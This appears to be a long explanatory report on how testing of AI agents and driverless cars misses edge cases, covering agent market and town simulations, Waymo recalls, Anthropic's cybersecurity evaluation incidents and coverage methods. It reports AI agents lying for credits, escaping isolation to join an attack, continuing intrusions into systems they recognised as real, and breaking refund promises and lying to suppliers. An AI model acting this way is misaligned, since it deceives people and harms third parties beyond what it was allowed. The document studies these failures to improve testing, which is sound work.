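Economists have tested people in artificial markets for decades, and their results give a standard for judging agents. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both announce prices and trade when their offers match. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that markets of language-model agents move towards competitive equilibrium, where supply equals demand, less reliably than markets of people. Behaviour also varied widely between model families and between market roles. Testing one trader alone can't show whether a market will move towards equilibrium, because the market price depends on everyone's offers.

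*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might search for a Mexican restaurant with certain dishes and free parking, exchange messages with the restaurants' agents, receive offers and pay. Leading models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when the search system worked ideally. Results became much worse as the market grew.

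All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. This bias can't appear in a test with only one restaurant. In a real market, it would give businesses a reason to compete on the speed of their agents instead of on food or price. This effect on real markets is a prediction, because the experiment used invented businesses and customers.

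### Five worlds of ten agents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where agents have many more ways to affect one another than they do in an auction. The town, built by the company Emergence AI, has more than 40 locations, and agents can talk, trade, write, vote and propose new laws. The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the software does not prevent them. Agents can die if they run out of energy or if the others vote to remove them.

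The researchers ran five such towns for 15 days, each starting with ten agents in the same roles. Four towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture of the four. In the table, punches, thefts and arson count as violations.

| Model | Agents alive at the end of its own town | Violations per 100 actions in its own town | Violations per 100 actions in the mixed town |
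|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The Grok town lost all its agents within four days. In the GPT-5-mini town, the agents broke few rules but failed to coordinate and never voted. Three of the ten agents survived in the mixed town. The Claude town had no violence or theft, but the researchers confirmed 18 cases of agents falsely claiming to have run out of credits, typically to get some from others.

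Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the population around it. Their main evidence is the drop in violations among Grok agents, but only three of the agents in the mixed town used Grok, and the town used for comparison collapsed in four days. The increase for Claude comes from three violations in 8,168 actions. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town ranged from 0.6 to 7.8 violations per 100 actions, a much larger difference than the one between the two towns.

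The researchers ran each set-up several times and say the overall pattern was consistent, but they report figures from only one run of each. They also chose cheaper models, so the results do not rank the companies' best systems. The evidence that the same rules can lead to very different societies is stronger than the evidence about why this happens.

### Are ten copies ten observations?

Ten agents that interact in a simulated town may not provide ten independent pieces of evidence. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether copies of a model remain independent after they interact. They made eight copies of a Qwen model that differed only in a private briefing about how to divide a budget. In one condition, the copies held 30 rounds of conversations, and in another, they had the same set of briefings but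 did not interact.

All the copies took a ten-question personality test before and after the conversations. The test has nothing to do with budgets, so a change in the answers suggests that the conversations affected more than the agents' views on the topic. The researchers added up the changes across five personality traits.

| Condition | Change in first budget problem | Change in second budget problem |
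|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Briefing and 30 rounds of writing alone | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefing and 30 rounds of conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Conversation increased the change by about 0.9, or an average of 0.18 points per trait. But writing alone produced roughly three-quarters of this increase, and the difference between conversation and writing alone was not statistically significant. Much of the effect may therefore come from a long history of generated text, with or without other agents.

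Correlation between agents in the same run is more direct evidence that the copies have become dependent on one another than a change in answers, since eight agents could each change separately. If each run has m agents and their results have a correlation of ρ, treating them as independent understates the variance of their average by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The highest correlation Zheng and colleagues found was about 0.13, which gives a factor of about 1.9 for eight agents, so the eight provide about as much information as four independent ones. In other cases the estimated correlation was slightly negative, so the evidence of dependence is uneven.

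Zheng and colleagues recommend counting each interacting population as one observation. This is sensible even when the measured correlation is small, because agents that read one another's messages may not act independently. It also means that finding rare group behaviour requires many populations. If a behaviour appears in one town in 100, researchers need about 300 separate towns to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, however many agents live in each. At 15 days per town, running them one after another would take about 12 years.

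### Deployed agents that meet one another

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and let researchers study interacting agents outside the laboratory. People can't post there directly, but they can send their agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) covers the site's first days, when more than 27,000 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Within days, agents had produced forms of government, religion and mutual aid.

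The agents' interactions were shallow. Conversations went no deeper than four replies, and only 4.1 percent of connections were reciprocal. The agents that wrote most about consciousness and community interacted with the fewest others. A researcher who looked only at the posts' topics could easily mistake the site for a working society.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour came from the agents rather than their owners. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) notes that the site had no experimental controls and that a security breach cast doubt on claims that agents were acting on their own. An agent may post about religion because its owner told it to. *Form Without Function* (2026), which covers more than 1.3 million posts, tries to separate harmful content that followed instructions from what the models produced on their own. Moltbook shows that large numbers of deployed agents can meet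 within days, but it is weak evidence about what they do without human direction.

Agents can also interact when nobody intended them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on a real company, Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the group achieved things its members probably could not have done alone.

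### A simulated society is also a synthetic environment

Developers can look for group effects by simulating whole populations, but these simulations also have gaps, and small errors in them can matter more than in a test of one agent. In the invented robotaxi company, a simulation might estimate that a storm will produce 1.3 requests per car per hour, which 12 operators can handle. If the real figure is 1.6, about 100 cars will be stopped at any moment, and the average stop will last more than four minutes.

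Developers also have to decide which other agents to include. A company can simulate copies of its own agent, but it doesn't control the agents that other companies will deploy and can't know how updates will change them. People may react as well. During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service and the city advised residents to stay at home. A simulated jam could look too severe if the simulation leaves out such decisions, or too mild if it assumes a prompt response.

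Simulated societies are hard to check against reality because there are few real cases. A developer can compare thousands of simulated customers with thousands of real ones, but a power cut across a city with a large driverless fleet may happen only once in several years, and the fleet and its software will probably have changed by the next one.

Researchers can at least test which results depend on their assumptions. Willis and colleagues varied how strongly users favour successful set-ups when imitating others. This changed the figures, but larger groups still carried a greater risk of poor outcomes. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than any particular percentage.

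Exercises with the real organisations can fill some of the gaps. SFMTA wants regulators to require robotaxi companies to test their emergency plans with city agencies, first in discussion-based exercises and, where an agency asks for it, on the road. These exercises could include the actual dispatchers, hotline and remote operators, but staging one with hundreds of cars would be hard.

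## What have deployed agents met that testing had not prepared them for?

Reports on deployed agents can reveal rare situations that researchers did not think to include in their experiments. Driverless taxis have some of the best public records, because companies in the United States must report certain crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo, whose cars blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut, relies heavily on simulation, so its failures on the road may show what simulation leaves out.

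### What Waymo simulates

Waymo says its software has driven billions of miles in simulation. In February 2026, it introduced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The model generates camera images and laser readings for scenes Waymo's cars have rarely or never recorded. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded residential street with floating furniture.

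Simulated mileage is a poor measure of coverage, because billions of miles can still consist mostly of ordinary driving. The simulated flooded street shows that Waymo can generate such a scene, but not how often the software has to handle floods before release or what it must do to pass. Waymo's recall filings do not describe what it had simulated before the failures, so the public can't check whether a particular situation was missing.

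### Five recalls in twelve months

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to file a recall, even if a software update can fix it. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so each recall covers thousands of driving systems, although far fewer cars made the mistake.

| Filed | Problem | Systems recalled | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving on while a school bus still showed its stop signals | 3,067 | Software update |
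| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, as an interim measure |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a remedy |
| November 2026 | Driving on after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | 4,488 | Software update |

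A recall does not prove that testing left a situation out. Waymo may have simulated it inaccurately, or simulated it well and released software that still handled it badly.

### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars usually slowed or stopped, but some then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to a combination of two features. The cars already had one that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off.

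This is emergent behaviour inside a single car. Each feature could have passed its own tests, because the fault appeared only when the new predictions fed into the older rule. A developer could look for the fault by testing the complete new software on a simulated stopped school bus, which is an ordinary scene. But if the simulated bus moved or waited slightly differently from a real one, the software might have made a different prediction, hiding the fault. The cars recognised the buses, so Waymo had clearly prepared for them in some way. There is no public record of whether its simulations modelled the buses inaccurately or never tested this combination.

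Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. They finished updating the fleet on 17 November. By then, Waymo had received 12 citations that it linked to the fault, and it reported no collisions.

Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after the company said it had updated the software.

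A later incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

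These findings are preliminary, but they suggest that fixing the original fault would not have prevented this incident. The car had stopped and requested help, but the remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. A simulator in which remote assistants always answer correctly could not reproduce this failure. A simulator that included their mistakes would also need a realistic error rate, which is probably higher when assistants have only a few seconds and a poor view of the bus.

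### Did the school bus fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's response that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

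A majority of incidents after the update does not by itself show that the update failed, because the period after it was much longer. About eight weeks passed between the first known case and the completed update, and almost a year between the update and the query. At a constant weekly rate, about six in seven incidents would have come after the update. Even if the update had cut the weekly rate by three-quarters, more than half would still have come after it. Growth in Waymo's service would increase the later share further, and school holidays would reduce it.

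Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is not public and that opening a query is not a finding. NHTSA's statement does show that the update failed to eliminate the problem, but not whether the remaining incidents came from the original fault, remote assistants' mistakes or something else.

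### Floodwater on a faster road

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers came to a flooded section of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going.

The software could therefore recognise floods and respond to them in some way. Slowing down is sensible for a shallow puddle, but a car can lose control in deep water. Waymo says the defect affects "higher speed roadways", which might mean that its tests covered floods mainly on slow streets. The simulated water could also have been too shallow or too easy to drive through. Or the software could have failed at something it had practised in accurate simulations. Waymo's filing is consistent with all three explanations.

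Waymo could make its first response without knowing which was right. On the day of the incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This narrowed the operational design domain. Doing so can protect passengers quickly, but it relies on predicting where floods will happen, and a blocked drain can flood a road that nobody thought was at risk. When Waymo filed the recall, it was still developing a final remedy.

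### Construction zones

Waymo had a similar problem with closed freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes one incident on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, Arizona. It restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

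Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that his robotaxi sped up among construction signs and lights and that police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential area.

Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If the software didn't recognise the zone, it may need better data about cones, signs and closed lanes. If it recognised the zone but gave another hazard priority, it needs training on both at once. A simulator could include thousands of construction zones and thousands of hazards but rarely combine them.

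The 13 incidents happened on only three dates, and the seven cars in May may all have made the same mistake at the same place. So the incidents are better evidence that the mistake was repeatable than that construction zones caused problems across the country.

In June, Waymo began installing software meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them more priority and slow a car that might already be in one. It returned to freeways on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

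In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get past a police rolling road block and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, the journalist Mack Hogan explains that officers in California sometimes slow traffic by zigzagging across every lane with their lights on, for example so that a crew can remove debris. Hogan recalls being confused by the first such road block he met, but he stayed behind the police car because it seemed obvious that he should.

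In a rolling road block, a vehicle weaves slowly across the road to hold back the traffic behind it. This is a good example of an edge case because a driver should normally pass a slow, weaving vehicle if there is a safe way round. The road block also has no cones or closure signs, so an agent that learned about closed lanes from those objects would have little to recognise it by. It is therefore plausible that testing didn't include rolling road blocks, but Waymo's public statements don't confirm this.

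### An officer out of sight

The other November recall concerns a situation that Waymo had known about for years. Digital Trends reports that the company began teaching its cars to recognise hand gestures in 2016, at first those of cyclists. *Waymo van successfully navigates intersection with broken traffic light* (Leftlane News, 2019) describes a video of one of its vans waiting at a junction for a police officer's signal. *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* (Hawkins, 2024) reports that an independent evaluation found the cars could respond to officers' hand signals.

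On 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and a Waymo car stopped at the line when one of them signalled, as TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* recounts from the company's filing. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

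A driver has to remember that an instruction to stop still applies when a lorry blocks the view of the officer who gave it. In the first section's terms, the car's observation changed but the state of the world did not. A policy that uses the whole history of an episode can handle this, but a test in which the officer always stays visible does not require the agent to remember the instruction.

Waymo's tests therefore included hand signals, and its cars had handled at least some of them correctly. The tests may not have combined a hand signal with a blocked view, or the software may have failed on that combination in testing without anyone treating the failure as important. Waymo began updating the cars in September and finished on 6 November, six months after the collision.

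### How do these failures fit with the crash record?

Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers mentions alongside the recalls. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's December 2025 figures as 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 91 percent fewer with serious injuries.

Waymo produced these comparisons itself. Outsiders can check part of the calculation, because the company has to report certain crashes to the government. For example, NHTSA received a report after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. The rate for human drivers is harder to establish, because it depends on which roads and drivers Waymo uses for comparison and how it allows for minor crashes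 that people never report. Underreporting affects the figures for serious injuries less, so those are probably more reliable.

If the advantage is anywhere near as large as Waymo claims, it is strong evidence that an agent developed largely in simulation can work well on real roads. But it doesn't show how much simulation contributed, because Waymo also tested its cars for years with human safety drivers.

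Waymo's cars can have a good crash record despite a series of recalls, because most of the incidents behind the recalls caused no collision and so hardly affect the crash figures. Some were still dangerous, since a car that passes a school bus puts children at risk. A single rare fault also barely changes a crash average, just as it barely changes an average success rate. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have five. If a fault at flooded roads added one more, the reduction would fall only from 95 to 94 percent.

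Overall crash rates still matter to someone deciding whether to ride in a robotaxi. A passenger who avoids one because of the school bus recall and drives home instead may face a higher risk of injury. But a company can't use a low overall crash rate to show that its cars respond correctly to school buses, because encounters with them make up a tiny part of the driving.

### When a simulated target turned out to be real

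Software agents have fewer public records of this kind, but Anthropic has published a detailed account of an unusual failure in the misconfigured tests mentioned earlier, in which Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the models reacted when they came across evidence that the systems were real.

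The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a piece of hidden information. The instructions described the setting as a simulation. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems, four of which affected the same organisation.

The model in those four runs was Claude Opus 4.7. In each run, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but it carried on with the attack. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. This was the most serious incident, and the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

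Before Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, it noted that doing so on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged, because it did not recognise the authorities behind the websites' security certificates, which were genuine, and because the date on the computers was in 2026. When automated scanners began to install the package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that had no connection with the test.

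The third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, also treated real computers as simulated for most of its run. It broke into one company's application, then noticed that the system belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic notes that only the most recent model stopped, which would fit with newer models responding better. But it warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, because the models worked on different tasks and saw different evidence, and two of the three incidents were single runs. The newest model might have carried on in the situation Opus 4.7 faced, or Opus 4.7 might have stopped if it had seen an unrelated account. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to give each model the same evidence many times.

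### Why would an agent dismiss the evidence?

Test designers deliberately add realistic details, so those details are not strong evidence that a setting is real. An agent that has practised in many convincing simulations has good reason to expect another. Mythos 5's reaction to the date complicates this further, because a language model's training data end some time before people use it, so the true date can look wrong to the model.

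Agents can find it difficult to judge whether a target is real, even with strong evidence. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Suppose an agent starts with that as its estimate of the chance that a target is real, then sees evidence 100 times more likely in a real setting than in a simulated one. The odds that the target is real rise to about 1 to 235, so the agent should still consider a simulation far more likely.

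But an agent can be right to think it is in a simulation and still be wrong to continue. Stopping during a simulation loses the testers one run, while continuing in a real setting may damage the systems of people who never agreed to take part. If the odds that the setting is real are 1 to 235, stopping is the better choice whenever that damage would be more than 235 times as bad as a lost run.

Most test environments cannot contain this edge case, because their designers try to keep real targets out. They could include a fake target, such as a harmless system made to look like a stranger's, and reward the agent for stopping. Anthropic does not report whether the models had trained on anything similar. It intends to train Claude further on this kind of behaviour, and also suggests the simpler measure of stating clearly which systems are part of the exercise.

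Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. The operational explanation is reasonable for the misconfigured machines, but it fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well, because that model continued after recognising that its target was real. The account is also Anthropic's own, and when it was published the company was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

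### A simulated shop and a real one

The company Andon Labs has tested agents in both a simulated business and a real one. In its simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from the prices, the season, the weather and the day of the week.

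Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Some failures began when an agent assumed a delivery had arrived before it had. The agent then never recovered from the confusion.

Also in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money over about a month. Staff persuaded the model to hand out discount codes. After one of them asked for a tungsten cube, it began to stock metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It told some customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and it did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15.

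The simulated customers could not have caused most of this trouble, because a formula set their purchases, increasing them when the price fell. Real customers could also ask for discounts, claim special treatment and start a craze for metal cubes, and each concession encouraged further requests.

The two tests are still only loosely comparable, because they used different models and the shop's customers were employees of an AI company, many of whom enjoyed seeing what the agent would agree to. An ordinary shop would have fewer such customers, though it might have more theft. The lack of good tools also contributed to the losses. In a second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and gave them better records and procedures, and the shop largely stopped losing money. The agents still ran into odd situations. At one point they were ready to agree a price for onions to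 be delivered months later, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

Andon Labs has since added some of the missing difficulties to its simulation. *Vending-Bench 2* includes suppliers who try to overcharge, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had ended a simulated year with about $8,000 on average. It also reported that the model had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and had lied to suppliers in negotiations.

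The agent was scored on its final bank balance and instructed to do whatever it took to increase it. The cheated customer could not damage the business by complaining to a bank or warning friends. A higher score may therefore come partly from conduct that would harm a real shop, so a high score alone doesn't show that an agent is ready to run one.

### Failures without a denominator

All of these cases show that a failure can happen, and often how. One car that drives into floodwater disproves a claim that the software always stops. The school bus filing also describes a specific interaction between two features, which a developer can turn into a new test. But to work out how often such failures happen, we also need to know how many chances there were to fail.

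Waymo's filing does not include the number of stopped school buses its cars encountered, so the 12 citations in it can't be converted into a failure rate per encounter. They can be compared with mileage. In October 2025, when NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, it put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. The citations cover about seven weeks, which works out at roughly one per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles involved no school bus. Twelve failures would be 1 percent of encounters if the cars met 1,200 stopped buses in that time, and 0.01 percent if they met 120,000.

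The count of failures is also incomplete. A citation requires an officer or a camera to record the car. The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras to catch offenders, so a city without them could seem safer only because it catches fewer. Waymo's first known case led to no citation. The undercount can be even larger for software. Claude models entered three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them when it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

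In Anthropic's review, a model broke into a real system in six of 141,006 runs. This rate does not measure how likely a model is to continue after seeing evidence that its target is real. To estimate that, we would need to know how many runs produced such evidence, including any in which a model noticed it and stopped before doing harm.

Comparing agents with people requires the same information for both. In the January incident, the camera recorded five other vehicles passing the same bus, but the recording doesn't show how many drivers stopped or how many never reached the bus, so it can't establish whether human drivers do worse than Waymo's cars. Waymo considered rates of illegal passing by human drivers before it decided on the recall, but did not include them in its filing. To support its claim that its cars now do better than people, it could publish how many stopped school buses they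 meet each month and how many they pass, along with the same figures for human drivers on the same roads.

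## How can coverage of known edge cases be measured?

Coverage is measured against a list of the situations that matter. A coverage figure means little without that list, because two companies could both report 90 percent when one has listed ten situations and the other a thousand.

### Coverage of what?

Developers can start the list from the operational design domain. For a shop agent, the domain might cover orders placed in the UK, conversations in English, refunds of up to £200, and hours when a human colleague is available.

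*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, applies the idea to language-model agents and argues that the domain should cover what an agent is permitted to do as well as what it is able to do. A hospital robot may be able to drive down a crowded corridor at an hour when hospital rules forbid it. Other conditions only restrict the robot. In a dim corridor, for example, it may continue at a limited speed. Outside the domain, the earlier safety evidence no longer applies, and the agent should fall back on a safe action planned in advance, such as handing over to a person. Tests therefore need to include situations just outside the domain to check that the agent recognises them.

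Narrowing an agent's domain shortens the list of edge cases to cover. When Waymo kept its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood, it had fewer floods to prepare for. This is a sound way to raise coverage if the agent stays inside its domain. A shop agent has less control over that, because a customer may write in Polish even if the domain excludes it.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that can occur when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard divides situations by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The table applies the same division to a shop agent.

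| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A customer returns an unworn jacket | The confirmation of a refund gets lost, and the agent pays again |
| Unknown | A customer uses new slang, and the agent understands it anyway | No example until someone finds one |

Fixing the agent makes a hazardous situation safe, and an incident can reveal a situation that was previously unknown. An update can also make a safe situation hazardous again, as Waymo's new prediction software did with stopped school buses. A coverage percentage describes only known situations, because nobody can count the unknown ones.

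### Writing the list for a software agent

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a balanced set of test scenarios that includes routine and difficult tasks, cases near or outside the agent's scope, attempts to make it do something forbidden, tool failures, conflicting instructions, outdated data, slow handovers to people and breakdowns in communication between agents. The paper also recommends a coverage record that lists the conditions, actions, consequences and safeguards included in the tests and identifies the gaps.

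A developer can turn classes like these into factors, each with a few values. The table shows one possible list for a shop agent, with ten factors of four values each.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Request | Exchange; return; refund; change of address |
| Order | Not yet sent; on its way; delivered; delivered to the wrong house |
| Identity | Confirmed by email; confirmed by name and postcode; check fails; caller is acting for someone else |
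| Amount | Under £50; £50 to £200; just over the agent's limit; unknown |
| Customer's information | Complete; incomplete; contradictory; changes midway |
| Language | Standard English; dialect; two languages mixed; garbled dictation |
| Tools | Working; brief timeout; partial data; lost confirmation |
| Policy | Clear; silent on the point; contradictory; changes midway |
| Intent | Honest; mistaken; dishonest; hostile instructions hidden in an attachment |
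| Other activity | None; another agent edits the same order; long queue for human help; systems slow from heavy use |

If an environment has ten factors with four values each, it could contain all 40 values and still miss many edge cases. For example, it might never combine a lost confirmation with a customer who changes their mind. But there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, which is far too many to test.

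### Covering pairs instead of everything

Combinatorial testing avoids this problem by covering every combination of values within each small group of factors. A simpler shop with three factors, each with two values, shows how it works.

| Test | Item | Customer proves identity by | Order lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In stock | Email | Works |
| 2 | In stock | Postcode | Times out |
| 3 | Out of stock | Email | Times out |
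| 4 | Out of stock | Postcode | Works |

There are eight possible combinations, but these four tests include every pair of values from different factors. For example, test 3 pairs an out-of-stock item with a timeout. Engineers call such a table a covering array.

The ten-factor list has 45 pairs of factors. Each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 720. One test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 pairs of values. Covering every pair of values therefore takes at least 720 ÷ 45 = 16 tests.

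Sixteen tests would cover every pair only if no test repeated a pair, which is impossible with more than five four-valued factors. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, give a lower limit of 19 tests for six such factors, so ten factors need at least 19. They also found a set of 24 tests that works for twelve factors, so 24 are enough for ten. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, notes that mathematicians know the exact minimum only in certain cases.

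A developer would use a program to build the array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several such programs, including ACTS and PICT. The array may need a few dozen tests, partly because the developer has to rule out impossible combinations, such as an unsent parcel with a delivery date in the past. Choosing tests at random is less efficient, as 24 random tests would cover about 79 percent of the pairs on average.

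Covering every three-factor combination takes at least 64 tests. There are 120 ways to choose three factors from ten, and each has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of values, for a total of 7,680. One test covers 120 of them. The 24 tests that cover every pair therefore cover at most 37.5 percent of the three-factor combinations.

The choice of factors also affects what full coverage of pairs guarantees. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, makes this point about the type and strength of a disturbance. In the shop, a developer could treat the type of tool fault and its duration as two factors with four values each. Full pair coverage would then guarantee that every type of fault occurs with every kind of language, but not that a long timeout occurs with garbled dictation. If the developer instead combined type and duration into one factor with 16 values,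 full pair coverage would guarantee that too, but would need at least 64 tests. The developer could report 100 percent coverage of pairs in either case.

Gupta's ReliabilityBench, for example, used coarse factors. Its main experiment ran all six combinations of three levels of rewording and two levels of tool faults, but each level mixed several kinds of change. The experiment therefore covers "medium rewording with faults" without guaranteeing a case in which a customer corrects themselves just as a request limit takes effect.

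### How many conditions does a failure need?

Covering pairs is useful only if most failures need no more than two conditions, an assumption that evidence from ordinary software partly supports. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, one or two conditions caused most failures in its studies from 1999 to 2004, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. Estimates of how many software faults pair testing could find range from 50 to 97 percent.

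*Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* summarises six studies in which the most complicated failure needed four to six conditions, but describes the data as "certainly not conclusive". NIST (2016) knew of no failure that needed more than six. Such failures may still exist, but they would be rare, and investigators would find it hard to identify every condition involved.

NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for very strong assurance. The shop's ten factors would require at least 256 tests for combinations of four and at least 4,096 for combinations of six. A program can often run thousands of tests in minutes, but each test of an agent may need a simulated customer, a database and a way to score the result.

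An agent also has to repeat each test. If a combination makes the agent fail in 20 percent of attempts, a single run will miss the problem 80 percent of the time. It takes 14 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, so the 24 tests become 336 episodes.

It is unclear whether the same pattern holds for language-model agents. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, describes the pattern as an assumption of combinatorial testing. A language model can respond to small differences in wording that no short list of factors would include.

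Some failures of deployed agents fit the pattern. When a Waymo car drove on after losing sight of a police officer, the main conditions were a hand signal and a view blocked by a lorry. A list that included both factors would have required a test that combined them. But the order also matters. If the lorry blocks the view from the start, the car never sees the signal, and the test doesn't check whether the car remembers it. A developer would have to add "view becomes blocked after the signal" as a separate value.

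### How much do tests of language-model agents cover?

Few measurements of coverage have been published for language-model agents, and most date from 2026. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that traditional measures, such as the share of a program's lines that the tests run, don't show which tools an agent chose, what it remembered or how it passed work to another agent. Development teams judge for themselves when they have tested enough, which makes their results hard to compare.

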